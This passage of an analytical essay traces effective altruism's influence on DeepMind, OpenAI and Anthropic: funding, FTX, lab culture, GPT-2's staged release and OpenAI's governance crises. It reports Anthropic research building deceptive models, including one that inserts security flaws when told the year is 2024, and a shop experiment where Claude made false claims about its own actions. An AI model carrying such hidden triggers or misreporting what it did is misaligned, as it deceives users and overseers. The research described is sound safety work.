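Accounts of why Amodei left OpenAI differ. Metz and colleagues report that he thought the Microsoft deal was making the company too commercial, and that he and others asked the board to remove Altman before they left. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Karen Hao's 2025 book about OpenAI, puts more emphasis on trust. According to Hao, Amodei took the risk of catastrophe very seriously and came to see Altman's lack of openness, including about the Microsoft deal, as a danger to humanity and not just bad management. Amodei has since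 denied that he left because of Microsoft or because he objected to selling products. His company's later deals with Amazon and Google are consistent with that denial, but also with his having changed his mind.

Anthropic turned to people who shared its founders' fears. Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million, led by Tallinn. Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation close to effective altruism, also took part. Moskovitz's fortune had already paid for the OpenAI grant, so he had now helped to fund two competing labs. Other investors came from outside the movement, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Years later the Financial Times reported that Hassabis had also been an early investor, which Semafor took as a sign of how few people run the industry.

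Tallinn wanted his money "to displace money that doesn't care," as he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He had offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI but in the end put no money into the company. He also had mixed feelings about Anthropic, because it focused on safety but was one more competitor. He didn't take a board seat, and argued instead that it should go to Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy.

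Tallinn's theory has a weakness that became obvious within two years. Investors who care can displace those who don't only as long as they can supply all the money the company needs. Frontier models cost more to build each year, so a company that stays at the frontier will eventually need more than they can supply. In 2023 Tallinn called his plan a failure. He still thought Anthropic was the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, but he was unsure whether anyone should be doing its work.

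### FTX buys in and collapses

Anthropic, which then had about 40 employees, raised $580 million in its second round in April 2022, much more than in its first. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, led the round, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh joined it. About $500 million came from FTX and its sister trading firm, roughly 70 percent of all the money Anthropic had raised in its two rounds.

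Bankman-Fried had become rich on the movement's advice. As a physics student at MIT, he had lunch with William MacAskill, who persuaded him that he could do more good by earning a fortune and giving it away. By 2022 he was the movement's most famous member. His FTX Future Fund planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, much of it to reduce catastrophic risks. Hao writes that funding for AI safety research with ties to the movement passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that amount a year over the previous seven years.

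FTX failed in November 2022. Prosecutors showed that Bankman-Fried had taken billions of dollars in customer deposits and spent them on investments and other things. He received a 25-year prison sentence in 2024.

Anthropic lost nothing directly when FTX collapsed, because it already had the money. FTX's shares passed to the bankrupt exchange's administrators, who sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and used the proceeds to repay creditors. The price was more than two and a half times what FTX had paid, and the largest buyer was a company owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. Bankman-Fried never had much control over Anthropic, since Amodei says he noticed warning signs and gave him non-voting shares and no board seat.

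The movement fared much worse. The Future Fund's staff resigned within days, and many people who were counting on its grants never received them. The charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism later agreed to return about $27 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022. Many people in the technology industry stopped calling themselves effective altruists. Hao adds that the friendships, vocabulary and concern about extinction outlasted the label, which seems right.

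### When the money stopped mattering

Each lab began with money from people who feared AI and then found a technology company willing to pay far more:

| Lab | Early money from the movement or the older circle | First very large corporate deal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | $2.25 million from Thiel and his firm, 2010 | $650 million purchase by Google, 2014 | 289 to 1 |
| OpenAI | $30 million from Open Philanthropy, 2017 | $1 billion from Microsoft, 2019 | 33 to 1 |
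| Anthropic | $704 million in rounds led by Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, 2021–22 | $6 billion from Amazon and Google, 2023 | 9 to 1 |

The comparison is rough because Google bought the whole of DeepMind, while the other companies bought shares or made commitments over time, and because some of Anthropic's early investors had no tie to the movement. Still, the sums make it fairly clear when the movement's money mattered. Money from effective altruists and their friends mattered to DeepMind for a year or two, was never OpenAI's main support, and paid for most of Anthropic's first two years. By early 2023 Google had put $300 million into Anthropic, and in September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single round, about 18 times its first two rounds combined.

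After 2023 no donor in the movement could have kept a frontier lab running, or left one short of money by refusing to fund it. People worried about AI could still influence the labs by working in them or sitting on their boards, but they had lost whatever power they once had as investors.

### Would the labs have existed anyway?

Some critics, including many within the movement, hold it responsible for all three companies. Defenders reply that DeepMind is older than effective altruism and that a movement can't be blamed for what strangers did before it existed. Critics can fairly answer that effective altruists take credit for GiveWell and Singer's essay, although both are older than the movement's name, so they should also accept some blame for what else their predecessors did.

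DeepMind had few other potential investors, which is the best evidence that the older circle mattered to it. Before Thiel, the closest Hassabis had come to a serious backer was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who thought that building AGI had a deeply religious aspect. An auction in late 2012 is evidence that the circle mattered less. Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor, and two of his students had built a program that recognised objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind all bid to hire them, and Google won at $44 million. Metz and colleagues report that the bids were still rising when Hinton stopped the sale. Within about two years of DeepMind's founding, then, big companies were paying heavily for this kind of AI for ordinary commercial reasons. Hassabis might have found investors at that point, but he would have started later and with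 more competition.

The movement's contribution is hardest to judge for OpenAI. The company already existed when it received the 2017 grant, so the case for the movement's influence on its founding rests on ideas. Altman told Bloomberg, in an interview relayed by Fortune (2025), that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. A small group that took AGI seriously could have had an outsized influence then. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky supports this, but less than it seems to, because Altman had reason to enjoy crediting his fiercest critic. Musk might also have started a rival to Google out of anger alone, but that company would probably not have been a non-profit with a mission to make AGI safe.

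The movement contributed most clearly to Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI largely because of beliefs about risk that the movement had spread, and most of their first $704 million came from the movement's members and allies. It's less clear that they needed effective altruists' money. Inflection AI, which Suleyman co-founded in 2022, raised $225 million that year and $1.3 billion the next without relying on effective altruists. Anthropic's founders, as the team behind GPT-3, could presumably have done the same. The movement more likely made a difference by giving Amodei and his colleagues a stronger reason to leave OpenAI.

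Each lab also helped bring about the next. Hassabis frightened Musk, Google's purchase of DeepMind gave Musk a rival, and OpenAI trained the people who founded Anthropic. A small influence early in such a chain can matter a great deal later. Suppose, to use invented figures, that without the older circle DeepMind had a 70 percent chance of appearing, and each later lab had a 70 percent chance if the one before it had appeared. The chance of all three appearing would then be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. Someone could therefore believe that each founding was likely anyway and still think that the whole sequence probably needed Yudkowsky and his readers.

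Other companies could have taken their place. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. His LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced, because much of the book traces the race to the ambitions of Musk and Altman, and because hostile countries have agreed to limit nuclear weapons. There is good evidence for both views. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, in 2017 without needing a theory about human extinction. But Google had a chatbot before ChatGPT and chose not to release it to the public. Without OpenAI, something like today's models would probably still have been built, but the public race might have started years later.

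## How did this reasoning shape daily work and research inside the labs?

Hao (2020) reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. They treated the vote mostly as a way to bond, and their guesses differed widely, but half of them bet on a date within 15 years. At the time, many researchers doubted that AGI was possible at all.

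Karen Hao profiled OpenAI for MIT Technology Review after spending three days in its office and conducting nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, friends and outside experts, many of whom insisted on anonymity. She found that employees worked long hours and talked about their jobs through meals. Many went to the same parties and subscribed to effective altruism. Some readers called the article unfair in an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*. Another found the culture worrying because people so emotionally invested in their work tend to burn out.

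Hao says OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. Her later reporting for The Atlantic, adapted from her book *Empire of AI* (2025), draws on more than 90 current and former employees, including executives, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* Former employees who agree to talk have often left unhappy, so her sources may make the company look more divided than it was.

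In 2023, when Anthropic had 160 employees, it invited Kevin Roose of the New York Times to spend several weeks at its headquarters. He interviewed executives and engineers and sat in on product meetings before the launch of Claude 2. In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, Roose (2023) says he expected to hear about helpful chatbots but found the staff more interested in scaring him. One man had trouble sleeping because of AI. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, and a history of the Manhattan Project was popular in the office. But Roose also met Ben Mann, a co-founder who was "not too concerned," and came to think that many of Mann's colleagues felt much the same. Vox also visited that year, watched a meeting of the alignment team and interviewed several leaders.

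Gideon Lewis-Kraus of The New Yorker first visited in May 2025 and spent months reporting on the company. By then eight of its ten floors were closed to outsiders, and he had an escort even to the bathroom. In *What Is Claude?*, he describes employees who gossiped constantly about Claude, much as staff elsewhere gossip about their bosses. The dread that Roose had noticed is much less prominent in Lewis-Kraus's opening pages, though the two reporters were also looking for different things.

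### Recruits and their vocabulary

Members of effective altruist and AI safety forums encouraged one another to take jobs at the labs, especially OpenAI and DeepMind, which they thought needed more people watching for danger. *Gods and Demons* describes how the pool of recruits grew around 2021. The movement had warned about pandemics for years, so it gained new members when Covid came, and the jump in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-3 made AI seem more urgent. The newcomers joined Anthropic and also replaced many of the safety staff OpenAI had just lost.

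Effective altruists and AI lab staff met at conferences. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that Demis Hassabis had spoken at effective altruist events and that groups from DeepMind had attended Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference. Roose found that many of Anthropic's early hires were effective altruists, and that some wore clothing from the conferences to work. Labs did hire people through the movement, but these accounts don't give the number.

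The recruits brought a vocabulary that other people in the industry picked up. A person's "timeline" is when they expect AGI. In 2023 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told Roose that AGI, by which he meant a system as capable as a college graduate, was perhaps 5 to 10 years away. A person's "p(doom)" is the probability they give to a catastrophe, and "takeoff" is the step from AGI to superintelligence. A "hardware overhang" is a buildup of unused computing power that could let a later model improve suddenly. OpenAI's research plan for 2021 used the phrase.

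Another Anthropic employee told Roose over lunch that there was a 20 percent chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within a decade. Spread evenly, that is about 2.2 percent a year, roughly three times the current annual death rate from all causes worldwide. In a world of eight billion people, a 20 percent risk means 1.6 billion expected deaths, so a team that removed even a thousandth of the risk would save 1.6 million lives in expectation. To someone who accepts these figures, an ordinary week of debugging can seem more important than most careers.

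Stating a number helps colleagues find out how much they disagree. But the 20 percent and the thousandth in the example are both guesses, and a shared habit of giving such numbers can make a group's opinions sound like measurements.

### From thought experiments to research projects

Nick Bostrom's best-known illustration of misaligned AI is a machine told to make paperclips that turns everything it can reach into them. In a meeting that Vox attended, Evan Hubinger was planning a deceptive version of Claude with a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a secret goal of saying "paperclip" as often as possible.

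Kaplan warned Hubinger not to assume that the secret goal would survive training with human feedback. Simple deception might disappear in training because it is inefficient, which would mean that the standard methods worked better than people feared. Hubinger answered that this result would be hard to interpret, since it might only mean that the team hadn't tried hard enough to make the model deceptive. In one experiment he and his colleagues published in 2024, the model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024.

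This research took its question from philosophers, but its method came from experimental science rather than from estimates of how many people could live in the Milky Way. Kaplan told Vox that 15 years as a theoretical physicist had taught him that "theorists have no clue what's going on," and that researchers need contact with something real.

Interpretability has similarly mixed origins. Its researchers try to work out which patterns in a language model's numbers correspond to which ideas or steps of reasoning. People who fear deception want this because a model's answers can't prove that it is honest. The work also appeals to people who are curious about how minds function. Before Dario Amodei worked on AI, when he was interested in curing disease, he studied the retina at Princeton. He helped invent a better sensor for recording its cells so that he could see what a whole population of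 them was doing, according to Big Technology (2025), a profile based on more than two dozen interviews with Amodei and people who know him or compete with him.

Roose reports that Claude 2 took months to release partly because Anthropic's red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, kept finding new ways it could be dangerous. Other tests looked much less alarming. In 2025 Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs gave a version of Claude some money and a small shop in the lunchroom and told it to make a profit. Claude did not accept an offer of $100 for a $15 pack of soft drinks, sent payments to an account that did not exist, and lost 17 percent of the shop's value in one day by selling tungsten cubes too cheaply. It also claimed to have visited its partners at the home address of the fictional family in The Simpsons.

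A safety researcher and a company that plans to sell models for office work both want to know whether a model could earn money and act without supervision. The shop experiment was useful to both, and a reporter watching it could not have told whether the safety reason or the commercial one mattered more.

Some of the research had little to do with extinction. Anthropic's societal impacts team studies how people use Claude and how it affects them. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* describes the team eating breakfast together in the cafeteria and coming to the office five days a week. Deep Ganguli, who leads the team, said they wanted to tell the public the truth about what they saw in the data.

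### The release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. It could continue a news story or an essay for several paragraphs, though it often drifted off topic. OpenAI published only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam and abuse in bulk. It said it would release larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse.

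| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI's argument depended on nobody being able to recall a model once people have downloaded it. Waiting to publish a harmless model would set researchers back a few months, but the company could do very little about a harmful one it had already published. OpenAI also called the decision an experiment, because it expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted the field to practise before then. In its 2018 charter, it had already predicted that safety concerns would reduce what it published.

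Between releases, OpenAI and its partners collected evidence about GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found the text from each version. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text. By November, the company had found no strong evidence of misuse.

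The Cornell scores suggest that holding back the last version after August achieved little, because the August version was almost as convincing. Also in August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing. They put it online, so OpenAI's delay no longer kept a model of that kind from the public.

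Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. One joked on Reddit about whether to release his MNIST model, a beginner's program that reads handwritten digits. A contributor to the forum thread about Hao's article agreed with the decision to wait but thought OpenAI had announced it with an air of "it's too dangerous and powerful to release," and that this was no way to become a trusted authority on safety.

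Concern about misuse best explains the staged release of GPT-2, although a wish for attention may well have affected how OpenAI announced it. Some critics thought OpenAI wanted publicity, and it did get a lot. It also set up a for-profit arm the month after the announcement and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. But a company trying to protect a valuable secret would probably not have published the whole model in November. Academic custom doesn't explain the delay either, since machine-learning researchers usually published their models and code, so the delay annoyed many of them.

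In 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and sold access to it. The company said this would help pay for its research and let it cut off people who misused the model. Concern for either safety or revenue alone could have led to that choice, so the motives are hard to separate.

### Three clans at OpenAI

Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company contained at least three clans, which Hao's book names as exploratory research, safety and start-up. The research clan wanted to discover new AI abilities. The safety clan, which included many early effective altruists, wanted to understand and contain the dangers before the systems spread. The start-up clan wanted to move fast and get things done.

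Despite the safety clan's name, its most senior figure, Amodei, favoured speeding up AI development while limiting its use, according to *Gods and Demons*. He led the teams that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Several of OpenAI's most valuable advances began as safety projects, including its work on writing computer code and the scaling laws that predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Many people in the safety clan later felt that Altman had used their work for the opposite of what they intended. Their complaint was reasonable, but they had also made the models that other people wanted to sell.

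Amodei and Altman clashed most sharply over Microsoft. During the 2019 negotiations, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was the charter's promise to assist a rival that was close to AGI, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Altman denied it existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and made another colleague confirm it. This account comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which drew on Amodei's notes and is quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Altman says he does not remember the exchange.

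The disagreement continued at OpenAI after Amodei and his allies left at the end of 2020. Fortune (2024) reported that the company hired hundreds of people after ChatGPT appeared, often from product, sales and marketing, while earlier employees had tended to come from AI research or safety circles. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team for controlling superintelligence. The team broke up the following May, when its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." By April 2026 OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams, according to Tech Brew. Altman explained the departures by saying that his "vibes" did not fit with much of traditional AI safety, according to the New Yorker investigation cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation and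 it's just Sam*.

### Five labs compared

The movement had much less influence at some companies than at others. The table shows the companies' ties to the movement in about 2023, when they were easiest to see.

| Lab | Ties to the movement | Visible effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Many early hires, most of the early money | Choice of research, delays to releases, everyday talk |
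| OpenAI | A $30 million grant, part of the safety staff | Strong in the safety teams, disputed elsewhere |
| Google DeepMind | Some alignment researchers | Mostly within specialist teams |
| xAI | One adviser, praise from Musk | Little |
| Meta | None of note | Little |

VentureBeat reported that two of DeepMind's safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Sebastian Farquhar, identified as effective altruists. But Hassabis had built the lab around games, neuroscience and scientific discovery, and its 2023 merger with Google Brain added many researchers who had come for other reasons. Someone could work there on protein structures for years without hearing a colleague estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

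Elon Musk, who had called one of MacAskill's books "a close match for my philosophy," hired Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, to advise xAI. Hendrycks became interested in AI safety through 80,000 Hours, though he says he was never an effective altruist. Musk thought a very curious AI would be safe because it would want to keep humanity around. This conflicts with Bostrom's argument that a system can be extremely intelligent and still not care about people. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Despite Hendrycks's role and Musk's worries about AI, xAI had not adopted the other labs' practices.

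Meta is the most useful comparison because its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, rejected the movement's fears. He called the idea that AI would threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous" and argued for open research. In July 2023, Anthropic released Claude 2 as an online service, while Meta let people download its Llama 2 model. This suggests that beliefs about risk affected what a lab released. The difference could also be commercial, because Meta earns its money from advertising and could afford to give away a product that Anthropic had to sell.

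### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Some sceptics told Roose that the labs were spreading fear to market their products, since a chatbot that might end the world sounds impressive. In an interview with Big Think, Hao makes a broader version of this argument about OpenAI. She accepts that the founders may have been truly afraid but says their altruistic mission worked as marketing and helped justify the company's growth. Anthropic's focus on safety also gave it influence in Washington.

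Commercial interest explains less of a company's caution when that caution hurts its business. Anthropic kept its first Claude private in 2022 and lost the chance to release a chatbot before ChatGPT. The next year, Roose's main complaint about Claude was that it was dull and preachy and lectured users when it refused requests, which would not have helped sell it. As the company grew, safety and commercial motives became harder to separate. By 2025 most of its revenue came from businesses that built Claude into their own products, and those customers had good reason to want a model that wouldn't embarrass them.

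Long hours, secrecy and grand missions are common in Silicon Valley and can be explained without effective altruism, but start-up culture does not explain why people would discuss the probability of extinction at lunch. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent just over a year at OpenAI, compared its beginnings to Los Alamos, where scientists built the atomic bomb, and said it had then accidentally produced the most viral consumer app in history. Anthropic tells employees to hide their badges when they leave, and people with telephoto lenses have waited outside. Any company with such valuable software would take precautions.

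Science fiction influenced many of the founders before they had heard of effective altruism. Hassabis, Musk and Amodei have all mentioned Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines run a rich and peaceful civilisation. The novels may help explain why these men wanted to build AGI, but the fear of a system that hides its goals from its testers came from Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the researchers who read them.

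Amodei also had a personal reason that didn't depend on philosophy. His father died of a rare illness in 2006, and within four years a new treatment raised the survival rate from about 50 percent to 95 percent. He told Big Technology that he gets angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down, because he knows that a delay of a few years can lead to more deaths.

### Did the labs change people's minds?

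If most of a lab's employees believe that AI could be catastrophic, their work may have persuaded them, or they may have applied because they already believed it. The best evidence that work changed people comes from Kaplan, who told Roose that many had joined Anthropic sceptical of the long-term dangers and became worried when they saw how quickly the systems were improving. This is plausible, but Kaplan is a co-founder, he gave no numbers, and many people outside the labs became more worried in the same years. Sceptics who choose to join a company that calls itself an AI safety lab are also not typical sceptics.

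Hiring and departures can explain most of the visible change at OpenAI. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, Willison quotes French-Owen as saying that the staff grew from 1,000 to 3,000 during his time there. If, hypothetically, 60 percent of the first 1,000 employees feared a catastrophe and only 15 percent of the next 2,000 did, the share would fall from 60 percent to 30 percent without anyone changing their mind. Resignations like Leike's would lower it further.

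People also leave labs where most of the staff worry about AI risk. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril," according to Fortune (2026). Jacob Coxon left the company in September. He had been drawn to Anthropic by its beliefs about safety, and he left when he took those beliefs further than the company did.

To separate the two effects, researchers would have to survey the same people before they joined and again some years later, and compare them with similar applicants who went to work elsewhere. None of the reporters had such data. OpenAI's yearly vote on the date of AGI could have provided some of it if the company had kept each person's answers and published them with their year of hire.

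## How did these ideas shape the labs' governance, and did the safeguards hold?

Employees who fear a catastrophe can do little if their company's owners want to continue. In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who choose the chief executive. Shareholders can also remove or sue directors, who often receive part of their pay in shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that these arrangements push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first, even when doing so harms other people.

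Suppose that releasing a model would earn $100 billion for a company's 100,000 shareholders but carries a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone. Each shareholder would gain $1 million on average. If a life is worth $10 million, based on Jones's figure of $250,000 a year over 40 years, each shareholder's expected loss from the risk is $10,000, so they should vote for the release. But eight billion people face the same risk, and nearly all of them own no shares. Even if we value their lives at a hundredth as much, their combined expected loss is $800 billion, eight times the profit. A longtermist would also count future generations, who can't own shares.

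A government could forbid the release, but the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did not expect laws to keep up with AI, so they tried to give somebody inside the company the power to overrule its investors. According to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a founder who chooses such a structure has to believe that the company should serve society as well as its investors, that directors chosen by investors can't be trusted to do that, and that people who answer only to themselves can. The last belief is the hardest to defend.

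Fried and Reiter, who work at Harvard, know of only one earlier company with such guardians and a comparable conflict. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced an end to sales by the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and the next year it gave the licensee a permanent right to sell the ice cream. The directors hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter warn that guardians can also do too much, while most critics expect them to give in to commercial pressure and do too little.

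### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity without shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. In April 2018 it published a charter, most of which Dario Amodei wrote, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. In the charter, OpenAI says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, meaning that it must put humanity's interests first.

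The most unusual promise in OpenAI's charter is to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In a race like the one Armstrong and colleagues modelled, this would remove a competitor and the leader's reason to cut corners. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was, so if it wanted to keep competing, it could always decide that the rival didn't meet one of the conditions. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that don't mention stepping aside (Euronews, 2026).

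Donations could not pay for the computing power that OpenAI wanted. In 2019 the directors moved the staff and research into a new company that could take investors' money, and the charity kept full control of it. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, 100 times for the first investors, and the charity would receive everything above that. OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation," because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

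The cap makes most sense to someone who takes the prospect of AGI seriously. If machines could do most of the world's work, their owners might otherwise receive most of the world's income. OpenAI also excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to its technology, and its board would decide when AGI had arrived. That clause appeared to end in April 2026, according to Willison (2026), before the board had ever used it.

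OpenAI's 2019 structure gave its directors legal control over people with strong financial reasons to resist them. Employees held shares in the new company's profits, and Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion to it. The company's rules allowed the directors to ignore both the employees and Microsoft, even though they needed both to run OpenAI.

### Five days in November 2023

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year, and the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) describes the ties that some of the last six had to effective altruism:

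| Director | Position | Tie to the movement | Dismissal of Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None of note | Lost his job and seat |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair | None of note | Excluded from the decision |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Sympathetic views on AI | Voted for |
| Adam D'Angelo | Head of the website Quora | Director of Moskovitz's software company | Voted for |
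| Helen Toner | Georgetown University researcher | Former Open Philanthropy employee | Voted for |
| Tasha McCauley | RAND scientist | Director of Effective Ventures, a leading charity in the movement | Voted for |

Semafor counts D'Angelo among three directors with deep ties to effective altruism. That seems too strong, since his link to Moskovitz came from Facebook and business, although he had often voiced similar worries about AI. Toner and McCauley were much closer to the movement, but OpenAI had told a journalist in September that none of its directors were effective altruists.

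At noon on Friday 17 November, the four told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board," but gave no examples. Microsoft, which owned 49 percent of the company, learned of the decision only minutes beforehand.

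By Saturday, Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital were pressing for Altman's return, and OpenAI's managers were negotiating with the board. According to Fried and Reiter, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors during these talks that it could not be their duty to let the company die, and one of them answered that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever later testified that this director was Toner.

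Her answer shocked people, but it follows from the charity's purpose. If a company is likely to build a lethal AGI, humanity is better off without the company. But the directors never showed that OpenAI was such a company. That weekend they also discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. This was the closest OpenAI has come to combining with a rival, and the talks quickly failed.

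On Sunday the directors told employees that the dismissal was "the only path" to defend the mission. They replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. That night Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team.

By the end of Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and publicly said he regretted his part. Employees had money at stake, since investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. Many also liked Altman, and the board had given them no good reason to accept his dismissal.

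The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined D'Angelo, who kept his seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### Was effective altruism the cause?

Many people blamed effective altruism before the crisis was over. Jaan Tallinn, who had funded much of the work on AI risk, told Semafor that the episode showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes." Toner and McCauley, the directors with ties to the movement, did help remove Altman. His removal took four of the six votes, so it would have failed if either of them had opposed it, but the votes of Sutskever and D'Angelo were just as necessary.

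Later evidence mostly goes against the stronger claim that fear of extinction led the board to act. In October 2025, Sutskever testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. At the independent directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Murati, who was not an effective altruist. Sutskever also said the directors had rushed the process and lacked experience.

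Toner had given a similar account in a 2024 interview. She said the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the company's start-up fund. She also said he gave them inaccurate information about safety procedures. In autumn 2023, Altman had clashed with her over a paper she co-wrote that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. She said he then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

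At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, former directors again testified that Altman had misled them, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). The jury ruled against Musk in May, but it was not deciding whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman. The directors also had an interest in defending their decision. Sutskever's memo is better evidence because he wrote it before the crisis and then changed sides.

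The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The lawyers blamed a breakdown in trust and concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. They also found that Altman's conduct had not required the board to remove him. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

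Safety and honesty are partly linked here, because a board that is supposed to stop a dangerous release depends on what the chief executive tells it. His honesty therefore matters even when the directors have no concerns about a particular product. Still, the complaint began with senior executives who had worked closely with Altman, and it would have troubled many ordinary boards. The movement's influence is easier to see in what the directors did next. They held out for days as the company fell apart and considered handing it to Anthropic, while an ordinary board would have had to consider what the investors might lose.

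Jesse Fried told Gioino that the directors had achieved the exact opposite of their mission, because Altman stayed while the directors who cared about safety and leading safety researchers left. This is mostly fair, though D'Angelo, who shared some of the departing directors' worries, remained. It is harder to know whether a better-prepared board would have succeeded. According to an early report, the directors had not consulted lawyers or communications experts. If they had published the evidence in Sutskever's memo on the first day, fewer employees might have signed the letter. But Microsoft could still have offered Altman a job and the computing power to start again.

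### The 2025 restructuring

Altman had won, but the charity still controlled the company, which made it harder to raise money on ordinary terms. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the charity give up control. Former employees and Musk objected, and OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the charity. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring in October.

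The business is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of it and can appoint and remove all its directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not investors' interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block decisions on those questions. These powers are strong on paper, and Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors are about as free to harm investors as they were in 2023.

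Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the Foundation is run mostly by the people it is meant to check. An exception is Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board. If the others put growth first, the attorneys general are almost the only people who could object. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the staff or political strength to do so effectively.

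OpenAI also took the word "safely" out of its mission statement, as Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported. Fried thinks this matters little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. The end of the profit cap probably matters more. Suppose that the old limits for all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion. The charity would have received everything above that amount, and now it receives 26 percent of everything:

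| Total value OpenAI produces | Charity's share under the cap | Charity's share at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The $1 trillion figure is hypothetical, and the Foundation also holds warrants that could increase its share. But another figure would give a similar pattern. The Foundation does better than before if OpenAI becomes only a very large company, and much worse if AGI produces the enormous wealth the cap was designed for.

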